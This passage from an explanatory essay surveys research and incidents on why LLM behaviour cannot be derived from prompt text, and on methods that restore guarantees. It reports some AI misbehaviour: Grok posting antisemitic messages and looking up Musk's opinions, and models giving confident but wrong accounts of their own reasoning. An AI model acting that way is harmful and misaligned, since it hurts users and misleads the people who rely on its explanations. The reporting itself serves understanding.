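They then turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points, counted it as false if the rate moved by at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. A predictor saw the original conversation, including one of the model's replies, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

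Each predictor's score is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, GPT-5.5 scored 0.819, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.793. Opus correctly classified 73% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74% of those that didn't.

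Karvonen and colleagues made the task easier by removing most claims about behaviours without a clear cause, such as a character's name changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor edits. When they put these claims back, scores fell by only a few points. The task was also harder in some ways, because they had selected behaviours for being surprising and the false claims were all hypotheses that the agent had chosen to test.

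They also let the predictors use three tools that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. None improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's worse. One of these tools translates activations into English, but its output stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a Twitch streamer whom the user hadn't named, and it filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

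### Asking the model about itself

Five of the interviewed developers had asked a model to explain its output to understand its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested how reliable such explanations are. In one test, a model judged a quarrel after the user had stated an opinion. In another, it answered an exam question with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the opinion or hint, and checked its reply by removing that text from the prompt.

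They trained copies of two models on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about each model's own behaviour, then asked the copies the same questions. None of these claims came from this kind of test. The table shows how often each version predicted a change when there was one and when there was none.

| Model | Opinion: change | Opinion: no change | Hint: change | Hint: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
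| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so their answers carried little information. Training helped both, but even the trained 397B model missed 89% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its verdict. On new claims of the original kind, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8.

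The improvement did not seem to depend on any special knowledge a model has of itself. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. An earlier study by Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but its test was narrower and used only hints.

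Free-text explanations did worse than yes-or-no answers. Karvonen and colleagues gave five other models an untrained model's explanations of its own behaviour, but these didn't help them predict the effect of edits. After training, the explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they confidently named specific causes and were often wrong.

A model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Researchers asked Qwen3 8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

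### A forecaster trained on one model

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a separate model to make the predictions instead of using explanations. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. Their "behaviour forecaster" starts as a copy of the model under study. It reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from one run, then predicts either how likely the original model is to give the same answer again or how much the answer depends on each piece of the prompt.

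To get the right values for the second task, the researchers removed one piece of the prompt at a time, such as a single item of evidence, and ran the model ten times on what was left. If c is the share of the original runs that gave answer A, and c₋ₛ is the share that gave it without piece s, the effect of removing s is

(c − c₋ₛ) / c

with any negative result counted as 0. If nine out of ten runs gave the answer originally and three out of ten did so afterwards, the effect is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.67.

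They compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same runs without any training on the model under study. The tasks were checking claims against Wikipedia, drawing logical conclusions and, for OLMo 3 7B only, solving mathematical word problems. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means that the predicted order matches the true order exactly and 0 means that the two are unrelated:

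| Predictor | Removing a piece, OLMo 3 7B | Removing a piece, Qwen3.5 2B | Same answer again, OLMo 3 7B | Same answer again, Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.522 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.417 | 0.305 | 0.224 |

The forecaster did better than the readers in every comparison while using less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. Its lead was large when it predicted whether an answer would recur, but it led Claude by only 0.041 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.068) when it predicted the effect of changing OLMo's prompt.

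Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning text carries information that an ordinary reader misses. Their figures support this for repeated answers, where leaving the reasoning out of the forecaster's input lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316, but for removed pieces of the prompt the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. The forecaster seems to have relied mostly on the prompts and answers to learn which parts of a prompt affect OLMo's output.

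The forecaster also did worse on tasks it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its correlations for removed pieces were 0.37 on the Wikipedia claims, 0.45 on the logic problems and 0.65 on the mathematics. GPT-5.4, with no training on any of them, scored 0.62, 0.60 and 0.80. A few hundred steps of training on the third task raised the forecaster's correlations to 0.64, 0.66 and 0.85.

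Preparing that training takes many model runs. The test prompts averaged about 58 removable pieces, so at ten runs per piece, labeling one prompt took nearly 600 runs. The study also covers only deletions, on prompts for which the model gave the same answer at least 70% of the time, so it does not show whether a forecaster could predict the effect of rewording an instruction or adding a new one.

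### What a prediction that is usually right provides

Suppose the shop's developer has 100 possible edits to the system prompt, of which 10 would greatly change how often the assistant grants refunds. A predictor that did as well as Opus did with Gemma would flag about 7 of those 10, along with about 23 of the other 90. The developer could find most of the important edits by testing those 30 instead of all 100. But if the developer released the other 70 without testing them, about three of the important ones would be among them.

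Besides having a different error rate, a derivation from source code can reveal effects that nobody thought to check. The C programmer can derive that the new delivery rule affects only orders of exactly 50 without suspecting that case beforehand. The predictor can only assess whether an edit will affect a behaviour the developer has already named. A developer who asked about refunds could learn that a sentence about tone is unlikely to affect them, but not that the same sentence affects how the assistant handles complaints about couriers.

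If a C programmer's derivation turns out wrong, there is a mistake somewhere that someone can find. But if a predictor gives a prompt edit a 20% chance of mattering and the edit matters, the prediction may still have been sound, because one in five such edits should matter.

The predictors in both 2026 studies had already seen the model answer the original prompt, whereas a C programmer needs only the source code to predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues add that nobody knows how well a perfect predictor could do, because the outcome of some edits may be impossible to know without running them. They also acknowledge that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. Their automated investigations, each with a dozen or so edits, cost only about two dollars.

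### Surprises in deployed products

Companies have had to explain in public why a system prompt had effects they hadn't expected. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update that accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours.

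According to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in part, its engineers identified the three responsible instructions through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation means removing part of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. One instruction told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

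A careful reader might have worried about the first of these lines. The other two look like ordinary advice for a social media account, although telling a model to match the tone of a post is obviously risky when the post is hateful. That risk is much easier to see afterwards, and xAI needed experiments to find the lines even when it knew what had gone wrong. Its explanation is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because xAI has an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than the model's training.

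Anthropic confirmed in its account of the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 that a system prompt instruction setting word limits was one of three changes behind users' complaints. The company expected the limits to make the agent less wordy, and did not expect them to make it worse at programming. According to Anthropic, each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback. At first, neither the company's own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, as saying that the explanation appeared about seven weeks after the first change.

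### Edits that do what they ask for

Prompt writers are much better at predicting whether a model will do what an instruction directly asks. In Anand and Chattaraj's experiment, models followed a single instruction about format, length or content 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that stating a requirement usually made a model more likely to meet it. Developers rely on such effects every day, but they seldom publish anything about edits that worked.

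In the forecasting study, one of the 37 prompting techniques told the models to give no forecast if they thought they couldn't answer the question. It accounted for 38% of the 419 missing forecasts, which means that the models declined about 40% of the time with this prompt and less than 2% of the time with the others. The instruction clearly made the models decline more often, but the forecasts they did give were no more accurate than with the plain prompt.

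Some experiments use prompts that should push a model towards a particular answer. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small open-weight models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left the matter open. One version of the prompt drew attention to contradictions, and the researchers measured its effect as

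P(contradiction | contradiction prompt) − P(contradiction | neutral prompt)

They used similar prompts for the other two answers. They report measurable changes in the models' judgements and, in two further tasks, in the evidence the models chose. They stress that such changes are not necessarily improvements. A model that searches harder for contradictions may find more real ones but also report some that don't exist.

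An edit can correct a behaviour that nobody asked for. In the same month as the "MechaHitler" posts, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, often looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on sensitive subjects, although this wasn't in its official instructions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company added an instruction to the system prompt that Grok should not base its own preferences on its developers' public statements. xAI said the searches had stopped, but it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

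## Ways to get guarantees back, and what they cost

A developer who can't derive an assistant's behaviour from its prompt can still put a limit on how often it fails, and can rule out some failures completely. The methods differ in what they guarantee and in whether the guarantee still holds after someone edits the prompt.

### What 300 clean tests establish

Say the shop's developer draws 300 messages at random from those that customers have sent, runs the assistant on each, and finds no wrong delivery charge. If the assistant fails on a share p of such messages, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the developer can reject every p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is the value of p for which

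(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, the limit is 1%, and a single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. Claiming a rate "under 0.1%" requires 3,000 clean runs.

The limit applies only to the prompt, the model version and the mix of messages that the developer tested. If a sale brings in customers with discount codes, and few of the 300 messages mentioned one, the failure rate could be much higher. Running one message 300 times with random sampling measures the failure rate on that message alone. If inference is deterministic, every run gives the same output, so the 300 runs count as one test.

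The 95% limit no longer applies after an edit to the prompt, because even a new greeting could affect how the model handles delivery. The failure rate will probably stay about the same, but that is a judgement from experience.

Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose 20 versions of a prompt each fail on 1% of messages, and each version is tested on its own random set of 300 messages. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, so there is a 63% chance that at least one version passes. A developer who keeps editing until a version passes should test that version again on new messages.

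Few teams seem to work this way. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners, who described an endless cycle of finding a failure, adding a rule to the prompt and testing again. One had spent two months adjusting prompts until "at some point we just had to settle". Lee and Kahng built a system that suggests messages the prompt leaves ambiguous. When the model handles one badly, the developer explains why, labels some similar cases and revises the prompt. The system then compares the replies before and after the revision, and keeps every labelled case for later tests. In a study, 16 participants wrote more specific prompts and built larger test sets with this system than with a simpler one.

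The 3/n rule doesn't apply to such a collection, because its cases were chosen for their difficulty rather than sampled at random. The collection is useful for noticing when an edit brings back an old failure.

Tests of rewording have similar limits. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models questions such as whether to get a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 of these prompts, and two other models screened the rewrites for changes of meaning, which left 262. None of the four models tested gave reliably different answers to the rewrites than to the originals. The paper claims robustness only for those rewrites and leaves open whether other wordings would change the answers.

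### What a grammar can guarantee

If the shop's checkout needs a bare number, the developer can rule out replies such as "Delivery is 5" with constrained decoding, which restricts the model to tokens that keep its reply within a given format. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

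For example, the format might allow only "0" or "5". A customer asks about delivery without mentioning the total, and the model gives a 90% probability to "I", the start of "I need to know your total", 6% to "0" and 4% to "5". The constraint removes "I" and leaves "0" with 60% and "5" with 40%. The checkout gets a number it can read, but the model has guessed instead of asking for the total. Allowing a third reply, "unknown", would give the model a way to avoid guessing.

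Ordinary code enforces the guarantee at each step, so it holds for every prompt, customer and model, and the developer can rewrite the whole prompt without losing it. The guarantee can still fail if a length limit cuts the reply short, for example before the last bracket of a JSON reply.

But the guarantee covers only the form of the output. For a basket of 40, `{"delivery": 0}` and `{"delivery": 5}` are equally valid. Wu and colleagues define a constraint as a property that a program can check for any string, but whether a charge is right depends on the order as well as the string. To exclude the wrong charge, the software would have to calculate the right one, and then it wouldn't need the model for that.

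### Prompts with the structure of a program

Imprompt, the prompt language that Wu and colleagues designed, combines such constraints with variables, conditions and loops. It adds a few constructs for working with a model:

- `reason` gives the model one step of the task in English and returns its response.
- `as` has the model turn a response into a value of a given type. The type `Bool`, for instance, allows only "true" or "false".
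- `get` has the model fill a gap in a template and stores the result in a variable.
- `say` outputs a result.

In this language, the delivery rule might look like this:

```
let total = reason "Find the order total in {message}."
let free = reason "Determine if {total} is over 50." as Bool
if free { say "Delivery is free." } else { say "Delivery costs 5." }
```

Wu and colleagues wrote two compilers for the language. The baseline compiler turns the whole program into a single prompt and uses the program's text to work out a constraint on the reply. The model goes through the steps on its own, so it could conclude that the total is over 50 and still output the sentence about paying 5. The stepwise compiler sends the model one request at a time, and ordinary software chooses the branch. Once the model has answered "true", the customer will read that delivery is free. With either compiler, the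 model may answer "true" for a basket of 40.

The researchers write that "the semantics of a prompt language is defined by its compilation", so a developer who switches compilers may get different behaviour even if neither compiler is faulty. Adding structure also takes work. In one of their case studies, nine sections of legislation required 114 functions.

*PromptMN* (Dovdon, 2026) defines a lighter notation of 48 keywords, such as `%goal` and `%mustnot`, that an author inserts into ordinary English. There is no compiler. The prompt includes the keyword definitions, and the model interprets them. A person reviewing the prompt can find the prohibitions more easily, but the model is no more certain to obey `%mustnot` than "you must not". Dovdon reports that several recent models handled example programs correctly, including one that checks for prime numbers, and leaves large-scale testing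 to future work.

*Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (Cheng, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents Nightjar, a system that lets prompts inside a Python program use the program's variables. In the paper's example, a program stores which research papers cite which, and a user types "Update the graph so paper 5 cites 14". The model responds with requests, called effects, to do things such as look up a variable or leave a loop. Ordinary code, called handlers, carries out each request and returns the result to the model when needed.

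On six such queries, Nightjar succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 33% for a hand-written version that had the model write out the entire updated graph. Nightjar took 77 seconds, and the hand-written version took 31. Across their test programs, Cheng and colleagues report that the Nightjar versions were 4% to 19% more accurate than the hand-written ones, had 39.6% less code on average, and took between 0.4 and 4.3 times as long to run.

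The handlers determine exactly what each request does, but the model's output determines which requests are made. Nightjar makes a program harder to predict in one respect, because a prompt can change variables elsewhere in the program or end a loop. In the hand-written version, a programmer can see from the code that the prompt affects only the values it returns.

### Rewriting a list of instructions

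Developers can also keep the prompt in English and have a model reorganise it. Anand and Chattaraj tested this with the stacks of instructions that models had followed poorly. In a single call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped and turned them into a numbered checklist. Where two conflicted, it noted which had priority. A developer pays for this call once and reuses the rewritten prompt for every customer.

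For stacks of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's follow rate by 11.0 percentage points (95% interval 7.9 to 14.5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3 (1.2 to 5.5). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three, dropped by 1.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Anand and Chattaraj had predicted larger gains for all three.

To find out why the rewrite helped, they also tried padding the original list with extra text and merely changing the order of the instructions. These are the follow rates for stacks of 20:

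| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 0.627 | 0.453 | 0.204 |
| Rewritten by a model | 0.560 | 0.503 | 0.322 |
| Padded | 0.486 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| Reordered | 0.501 | 0.463 | 0.214 |

Padding and reordering had almost no effect on GPT-5-mini's follow rate, so its gain came from the rewriting. The model still broke about two thirds of the instructions after the rewrite. Reordering lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's follow rate by nearly 13 points, although the instructions were the same.

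Anand and Chattaraj call their method an instruction compiler, but it can't be trusted like a compiler because nothing enforces their instruction to the model not to add or remove constraints. Rewriting also can't make contradictory instructions compatible. For a developer, the method's most useful output may be its notes on priority. The developer can read them before any customer uses the assistant and correct the ones that favour the wrong rule.

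### Training a model to ignore wording

Researchers can train the model to respond in the same way to different wordings instead of changing the prompt. They usually do this by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model on several phrasings of each task. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which determines whether to raise or lower each weight and by how much. Standard training averages the gradients from different wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that in Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging cancelled out about a fifth of the gradients' size.

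Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES combines the gradients differently:

1. For each wording, it sets the smallest 20% of the proposed changes to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes in each direction and picks the direction with the larger total.
3. It averages only the changes in that direction.

If four wordings would change a weight by +0.6, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.05, and the first step removes the +0.05, the remaining positive changes add up to 1.1 and the negative to 0.4. Because the positive total is larger, the method changes the weight by the average of +0.6 and +0.5, which is 0.55. Averaging all four changes would have given about 0.19. A second method, Prompt-DARE, removes changes at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

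Sadrieh trained four models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. The main measure was how much a model's score on a question varied between wordings, counting only questions that the model could answer with at least one wording. For the two smallest models, the new methods roughly halved this variance. Accuracy fell somewhat for Llama 3.2 1B but not for Qwen3 0.6B.

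The advantage disappeared for the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA's updates don't combine well weight by weight, but these models were also larger than the others, so the experiment can't show whether size or training method was responsible.

Reducing variance also doesn't ensure correct answers. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model's answers had varied most. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

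With every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings of a task remained large, at 34% to 57% of the model's average score. These scores measure how much a reply overlaps with a reference answer. The gap shrank for all four models when Sadrieh checked only which permitted answer had the highest probability, so some of it reflects how the models expressed their answers. Finding the best wording for a task wouldn't remove the problem either, because about 54% of the variation on individual questions came from different wordings suiting different questions.

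A more direct approach is to penalise the model during training whenever two wordings of the same prompt lead to different probabilities for the answer. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) found that this made the two Llama models more consistent than any other method did on the tasks used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks. Training on varied wordings without the penalty usually worked as well or better.

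Stability may be easier to achieve for a narrow skill. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce random values from a distribution described in the prompt, using only one template. The improvement persisted when the prompt began with a sentence about the weather or gave the same details in JSON. For several larger models, rewording made almost no difference.

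All of this requires access to the model's weights, which a team using a commercial model normally lacks. Sadrieh's experiments took 3,000 GPU hours. The training produces a tendency that someone still has to measure, because nobody can derive from the training that a particular new wording will be safe.

### Checking the code instead of the prompt

When a model writes a program, the developer can check the program instead of working out the prompt's effects. If the check is a formal proof, the model can write that too. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of LLMs, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

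In October 2026, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software for crashes on huge numbers of generated inputs but can't cover every possible input.

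EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these test programs, the proofs show that any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Their total length, given in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), is more than 4,000 times that of the CompCert proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote them for Rocq, the current name of the Coq system that Leroy used, and that it found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

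The proofs are about compiled machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on a formal description of the RISC-V processor and the Linux environment. Such descriptions can be incomplete, as CompCert's users found when its description of PowerPC assembly lacked a size limit. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs or uses of a library that the test programs don't exercise.

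More importantly, a program can finish normally and still give the wrong result. A delivery function that wrongly charges 5 on every order never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs like this, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Where people have written the rules down, a proof can show that the software follows them. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

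For most software, somebody has to write the specification first, and a model that writes it may get it wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept that proof.

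Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard specifications are, but the studies they cite support them. In one, the software accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, models' descriptions of real systems almost always had correct syntax but matched the actual code only about 46% of the time.

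A person therefore still has to read the specification. In the shop example, they have to decide whether tax counts towards the 50, which no proof can settle. But a specification has a defined meaning, and once the code is proved to meet it, changing the prompt that produced the code has no effect unless the developer regenerates the code.

### Whether an exact prompt is a program

Precise English alone doesn't make a prompt a program, although several of these methods add formal language to a prompt, which seems to support the claim that a completely exact prompt would be one. Two careful readers would work out the same charge for every order from the sentence "Delivery costs 5, or nothing if the total after discounts and before tax is more than 50.00." In a prompt, that sentence still only influences what the model does.

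To make the behaviour as exact as the sentence, the developer also needs fixed rules for interpreting the text and software that always follows them. Text that has both is a program, even if it resembles English. For example, the database query `SELECT name FROM orders WHERE total > 50` consists mostly of English words. The prompts in the proof by Qiu and colleagues, which are sequences of machine operations, also meet both conditions.

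So the claim is right if "exact" means that a reader can derive the behaviour from the text, but adding detail to a prompt does not gradually turn it into code. A 30-page prompt lacks a formal semantics just as a one-line prompt does, and it has many more instructions that can interfere with each other.

A developer can also make only some parts exact. An Imprompt program run by the stepwise compiler has exact branches and inexact English inside the quotation marks. The shop could calculate the delivery charge in C, take the total from the checkout rather than from the conversation, and have ordinary software insert the result into the assistant's reply. The model would choose the words around the number but couldn't change the number.

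### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

*But LLMs are not deterministic!* gives the most general defence of building on models that nobody can predict exactly. It points out that computers already contain many unpredictable parts, such as threads that run in varying order, caches that depend on earlier activity, and outside libraries that change without warning. Engineers get dependable results from these parts by adding checks and ways to recover from errors, and the post recommends doing the same for LLMs with detailed specifications, tests and human review.

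In CompCert, for example, the register allocator had no proof, but a simple proven checker made that harmless. Now suppose a model writes a correct function 90% of the time, a perfect checker examines each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After three attempts, only one task in 1,000 (0.1³) still has no answer, and the checker has accepted no wrong answers.

The result depends on the checker. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which LLM judges missed a quarter of the faults in model-written specifications. If the checker in the example also passes a quarter of the wrong functions and all of the right ones, then 90% of first attempts are right and accepted, 2.5% are wrong and accepted, and the rest go back for another try. About 2.7% of the accepted functions (2.5/92.5) will be wrong, however many tries the developer allows. Attempts also may not be independent, because a model that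 misunderstands a rule once is likely to misunderstand it again.

The shop can write a perfect checker for the delivery charge because the order determines the right answer. Nobody knows how to write one for tone, judgement or honesty. A program can search a reply for insults, but "I understand your frustration" may calm one customer and annoy the next. To check whether "we have no record of your parcel" is honest, a program would need a list of the records the assistant retrieved and a way to determine whether it searched in the right place. The shop can use an LLM to check these qualities approximately, but the results change with the wording of that LLM's instructions.

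Even people can't fully specify their standards in advance. Lee and Kahng discuss earlier research on "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they look at a model's outputs. A shop manager may not know what counts as too apologetic until after reading 50 apologies. Tests based on those judgements can catch many bad replies, but they can't define a good one for a situation nobody has considered.

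The shop can still limit what a bad judgement costs. Ordinary code can cap the assistant's refunds at 20 and send larger requests to staff, regardless of what the prompt contains or how persuasive the customer is. The assistant may still refuse a customer who deserves a refund, or grant one to a customer who doesn't, but no single refund it grants on its own can exceed 20.
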